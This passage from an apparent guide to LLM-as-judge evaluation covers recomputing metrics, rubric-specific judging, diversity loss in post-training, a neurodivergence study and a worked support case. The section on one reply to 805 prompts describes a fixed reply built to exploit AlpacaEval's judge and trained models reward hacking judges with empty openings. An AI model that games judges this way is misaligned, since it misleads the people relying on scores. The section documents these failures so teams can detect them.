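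The team should first check whether the judge's score could have stayed flat despite a real change. A judge that gives nearly every text the same score, as Mistral Small 3.2 did, will have a flat average even if quality changes, and judge drift can cancel out a real change. The team can test for drift by having the current judge re-score the old answers, and for insensitivity by including a few deliberately spoiled ones.

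| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The metric is at fault | Recompute it on the stored text of both batches, and count a sample by hand | The change shrinks or disappears |
| The change matters, but the judge misses it | Ask a judge about the specific property, and have people compare answers without knowing the version | The property got worse, and readers prefer the old answers |
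| The change is harmless | The same two tests | Readers see the difference but have no clear preference, in a sample large enough to reveal one |

More than one explanation can be true at once, so finding a fault in the metric is no reason to skip the other tests.

### Recomputing the metric

The easiest test is to recompute the metric for both saved batches with one version of the software. If the change disappears, the original runs used different software or settings.

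Recomputing a metric can't expose a rule that is consistently wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a rule, used to test software that reviews contracts. The software had to quote the problematic passage, and its quotation passed if the Jaccard word overlap with a human reviewer's quotation was at least 0.50. Correct quotations failed when they left out standard legal wording or used an ellipsis to skip text.

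Suppose the reviewer's passage has 40 distinct words. The old version quotes 30 of them, an overlap of 0.75, and the new version quotes only the 18 that matter, an overlap of 0.45. The pass rate falls, although a lawyer would accept both quotations. Recomputing the overlap gives 0.45 every time, but reading a few of the failures would reveal the problem.

### Asking a judge about one property

An overall score can hide a change in one property. If a rubric averages five criteria and one of them falls by a full point, the overall score falls by only 0.2. A separate question about that property is more likely to detect the change.

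*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on role-playing chatbots. A judge had to tell replies that fit an assigned personality from fluent replies that did not. It either gave each reply a single overall rating or answered separate questions about the reply's aim, its attitude to the other person and its style, and a program averaged the results. With Qwen2.5 as the judge, the fitting reply scored above all the others in 49.3% of groups with the overall rating and 78.8% with the separate questions. On a harder set, the figures were 36.5% and 68.2%.

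Part of this gain probably comes from finer scores. Overall ratings often tie, and a tie counts as a failure here. The separate questions produced probabilities, which rarely tie. On a pairwise measure that appears to give partial credit for ties, the gains were about 7 and 9 points.

The new question needs its own test. If the team is worried about missing warnings, someone can delete the warning from 30 good answers and reword 30 others without changing their meaning. The judge should mark down the first group and not the second.

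### Reading the answers that moved most

Human readers can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask the judge about. The team picks the prompts on which the metric moved most and shows readers the old and new answers in random order, without revealing which version wrote which answer or which metric moved. Readers choose the more useful answer and explain why. As a control, they also compare a similar number of pairs on which the metric changed little. If they preferred the old version in both groups, that would suggest the preference comes from something other than the change in the metric.

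Some prompts will top the list only because the model happened to write one unusual answer. To avoid this, the team can choose the prompts from one run and have people read fresh answers to the same prompts. If the fresh answers barely differ, the change on those prompts was mostly noise.

With 100 pairs and no ties, an even split has a 95% margin of about 10 points, so the true preference could still be 60–40 for one version. If readers find harm, the team needs a random sample to estimate how common it is, since the pairs that moved most are not typical.

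### Why a judge of single answers misses sameness

Some properties belong to a set of answers and not to any one of them. A judge's average over n answers is

average = [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)] / n

The judge scores each answer by looking only at that answer and its prompt, so the average score doesn't measure how similar the answers are to each other. Suppose ten people ask for a bedtime story and get ten different stories, each scored 8. If the next version of the model gives all ten people the same story, and it also scores 8, the average is still 8. Pairwise comparison between versions has the same limitation, because the judge compares each new story with an old one, not with the other new ones.

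A judge can assess novelty only against the texts it is given. In their study of a social platform for AI agents, Shekkizhar and Earle had a judge rate how much new information each comment added, but gave it only the comment and the original post, not the earlier comments. In a word count over whole threads, an average of only 32.3% of the words in the 15th comment were new to the thread. Some decline is inevitable as text accumulates, so the team would need a baseline, such as comments drawn from unrelated threads.

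One remedy is to show the judge the whole set. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 a math problem and 32 solutions together and asks it to score how diverse the solutions are in reasoning, formulas and overall approach. A team should test such a prompt on sets with known duplicates before relying on it.

Another remedy is to have the judge label each answer and have a program count the labels. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* does this with genre, style and tone. Across these labels and quality checks such as completeness, the judge agreed with the combined human labels 89.9% of the time on 100 stories, while people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. On genre, style and tone, people agreed less often than they did on quality, and the judge matched the combined human labels slightly more often than people matched each other. Combining labels removes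 some individual quirks, so this doesn't show that the judge is a better reader than a person.

A team can also leave sameness to an embedding metric and use the judge only for quality, as *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) does.

### Diversity lost in post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* follows the open Olmo 3 models through this process on 15 tasks. It covers 16 models, counting 13 published versions and reruns of three of them with reasoning turned off. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt. On tasks with no checkable answer, GPT-4.1-mini compared individual answers with a reference or with the base model's answer.

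The table shows the mean embedding distance among the 16 answers, the Vendi score (the effective number of different answers), length-adjusted word variety (EAD) and the judge's results. The first row compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The other two rows cover one stage of Instruct's post-training, in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Task | Mean distance | Vendi score | Word variety | Judge's win rate |
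|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 to 0.202 | 6.9 to 2.6 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 97.3% against the base model |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.223 to 0.075 | 2.4 to 1.5 | 0.43 to 0.53 | 20.0% to 95.4% against references |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 0.268 to 0.202 | 3.0 to 2.4 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 72.2% to 70.4% against references |

For the Reddit summaries, mean distance fell by a quarter, while the judged win rate fell by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance with 500 prompts. For stories, the judge's result and the loss of variety don't contradict each other. The final model probably writes better stories than the base model, but people who give it the same prompt will get stories that are much more alike.

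Whether this matters depends on the task. Sixteen summaries of the same post should resemble one another, so an unchanged judge score may be appropriate there. Similarity is a bigger concern for a site that publishes thousands of stories.

Word variety rose in all three rows while variety in meaning fell. A team using only a lexical metric would have concluded that the answers had become more diverse. The base model may also have repeated itself within answers, which would lower its word variety and exaggerate the rise.

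Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers calculated the mean distance between all 16 answers and then between only the correct ones. From the base model to the final Instruct model, distance on the coding test HumanEval fell from 0.411 to 0.093 among all answers but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones, so most of the loss there came from eliminating errors. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, distance fell almost as much among correct answers (0.333 to 0.155) as among all answers (0.349 to 0.154). The HumanEval comparison is uneven, though, because the base model solved few of the problems, and those were probably easy ones with less varied solutions.

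Diversity among correct answers can be useful in practice. Two of the models each solved about 49% of algebra problems with one attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with more varied correct answers. It raised accuracy by 7 points for the other model, whose mean distance was less than half as large.

More variety isn't always an improvement. The researchers conclude that turning off reasoning does not restore diversity, but their table shows exceptions for summaries. On TL;DR, turning off reasoning doubled the final Think model's mean distance from 0.161 to 0.323. Its win rate with the judge fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, so the extra variety probably came from worse summaries.

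### One reply to 805 prompts

A judge can miss what a trivial check on the set of replies would catch. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, 2024) submitted the same reply, unrelated to any question, to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. They had designed the reply to exploit the judge, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The raw win rate was 76.9%, so correcting for length inflated the score further.

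Other fixed replies, written only to sound persuasive, won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge did not accept just any irrelevant text. But a count of distinct replies would have exposed both kinds immediately, because there was only 1 distinct reply in 805 (0.12%). The spread of reply lengths would also have raised suspicion, because it was zero, but the average length might not have, since the fixed reply used on another benchmark was a plausible 205 tokens long. Zheng, Pang and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could make such replies less obvious, so a team should check for overlap between replies as well as exact copies.

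Later work found similar failures without anyone submitting a fixed reply. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model learned to write short openings with no solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. Reply length fell below 30 tokens, so a simple length metric would have revealed the problem while the judge's score still looked good.

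Judges differ greatly in how often they accept empty replies. On one of the test sets used by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 66% and Claude 4 accepted 0.7%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges on 14 kinds of empty reply to math problems. One judge accepted no kind on more than 0.4% of problems, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind.

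A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited. Lyu and colleagues used two related judges to train models on hard problems. The models learned to exploit the more accurate judge (0.979) in all three runs and the less accurate one (0.933) in only one. The researchers had made exploitation more likely by adding empty replies to the models' earlier training, and comparison runs without those replies showed no exploitation. They tracked empty replies with fixed rules, which recognized all 6,123 labeled examples and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions.

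The change can be less drastic than a collapse into empty text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that training a small model on a judge's rubric scores raised its measured repetition of word sequences from 11.51 to 13.58. A method that used pairwise comparisons and a planned order of training lowered it to 7.52. A team that optimizes a product against a judge should track repetition as well as length.

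### Responses to users who disclose neurodivergence

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) measured how a chatbot's answers change when it learns that a user has ADHD, autism or dyslexia. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered 24 prompts for four invented user profiles under three conditions, giving 576 answers in total. The first condition had no system prompt. The second put the user's profile in the system prompt. The third also included instructions to use headings and small steps, acknowledge the user's experience, and not advise the user to hide neurodivergent traits.

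The study used fixed procedures to compute structural metrics, such as headings and words per step, and surface metrics, such as hedges and emojis. Two LLM judges rated six aspects of possible harm, including whether an answer encouraged the user to hide those traits, which the study calls masking. The table compares the other two conditions with the one that had no system prompt.

| Measure | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
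|---|---|---|
| Headings per answer | +1.57 | +2.24 |
| Tokens per answer | +38.8 | +83.8 |
| Words per step | +6.0 | +12.6 |
| Encouragement of masking, Claude (0 to 4) | 0.56 to 0.58 | 0.56 to 0.31 |
| Encouragement of masking, GPT (0 to 4) | 0.78 to 0.76 | 0.78 to 0.50 |

When the models received only the profile, the layout metrics changed but the masking score did not. The score is probably sensitive enough to detect a change, because it fell when the models received explicit instructions, and the judges' agreement on masking passed the study's threshold, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. The profile changed the form of the answers but apparently not their advice on masking.

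Only one other aspect, how well the answer acknowledged the user's experience, passed the threshold. Agreement was too low on infantilizing, stereotyping, pathologizing and refusing. All four were rare, which may explain the low alpha, as with Command A's refusal verdicts. Either way, an unchanged score on one of these measures would be weak evidence that the harm had not changed.

Surface features changed too. Hedges such as "maybe" fell from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5 in both conditions with a profile, and emojis rose from almost none to about one. Gupta and Buryi argue that the adaptation is mainly structural, not cosmetic, because headings and detail per step increased. But the third condition asked for headings, so the increase in headings is partly due to the models following instructions. No people rated the answers, so the study can't show whether the new structure helps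 neurodivergent users.

List density, the share of lines that are bullet points, hardly changed with the full instructions (+0.002). It can stay flat even when answers get longer and contain more bullet points.

### A worked case in which list use doubles

In this invented example, a software company sends the same 400 support questions to its assistant in May and September. The share of replies that contain a list rises from 30% to 60%. The judge's average score is 7.8 both times, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.12 to 0.12. The current judge gives the stored May replies an average of 7.8 and gives lower scores to replies the team deliberately spoiled, so the team trusts that the average has not changed.

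The team then recomputes the metric with the same parser for both months. The September figure stays at 60%, but the May figure rises to 36%, because the old parser missed lists that began with a dash. This fault accounts for 6 of the 30 percentage points. A hand count of 50 replies confirms the new figures, so the remaining 24 points are a real change: 110 replies gained a list and 14 lost one.

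A support engineer suggests that a short list might do harm by dropping the conditions that troubleshooting advice often depends on, such as "reinstall only if the restart fails". Of the 110 replies that gained a list, 36 answer troubleshooting questions. The team first confirms that a judge detects conditions deleted by hand, then uses it to check whether each of these replies states when its steps apply. The judge passes 33 of the 36 May replies but only 17 of the September ones. Among 40 troubleshooting replies whose layout stayed the same, it passes 37 from May and 36 from September.

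Support staff then compare pairs without knowing the versions. Before they start, the team decides to analyze troubleshooting questions separately.

| Questions whose replies gained a list | Pairs read | Prefer May | Prefer September | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 20 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 40 | 12 | 19 | 9 |

On troubleshooting questions, readers voted 15 to 2 for May over September. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. On the other questions, the split of 12 for May and 19 for September could easily be chance. Pooling the rows would give 27 votes for May and 21 for September, which looks like no clear difference.

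The overall judge gave the troubleshooting replies the same average score in both months, so gains on other questions were not hiding a drop. Its rubric covered clarity and accuracy, and a list of correct steps can meet both criteria while leaving out when to use them. The company keeps the lists for other questions, tells the assistant to state the condition for every troubleshooting step, and adds that requirement to the judge's rubric. It then generates new replies and repeats the blind comparison on troubleshooting questions, because a higher score on the new criterion would not by itself show that the replies were more useful.
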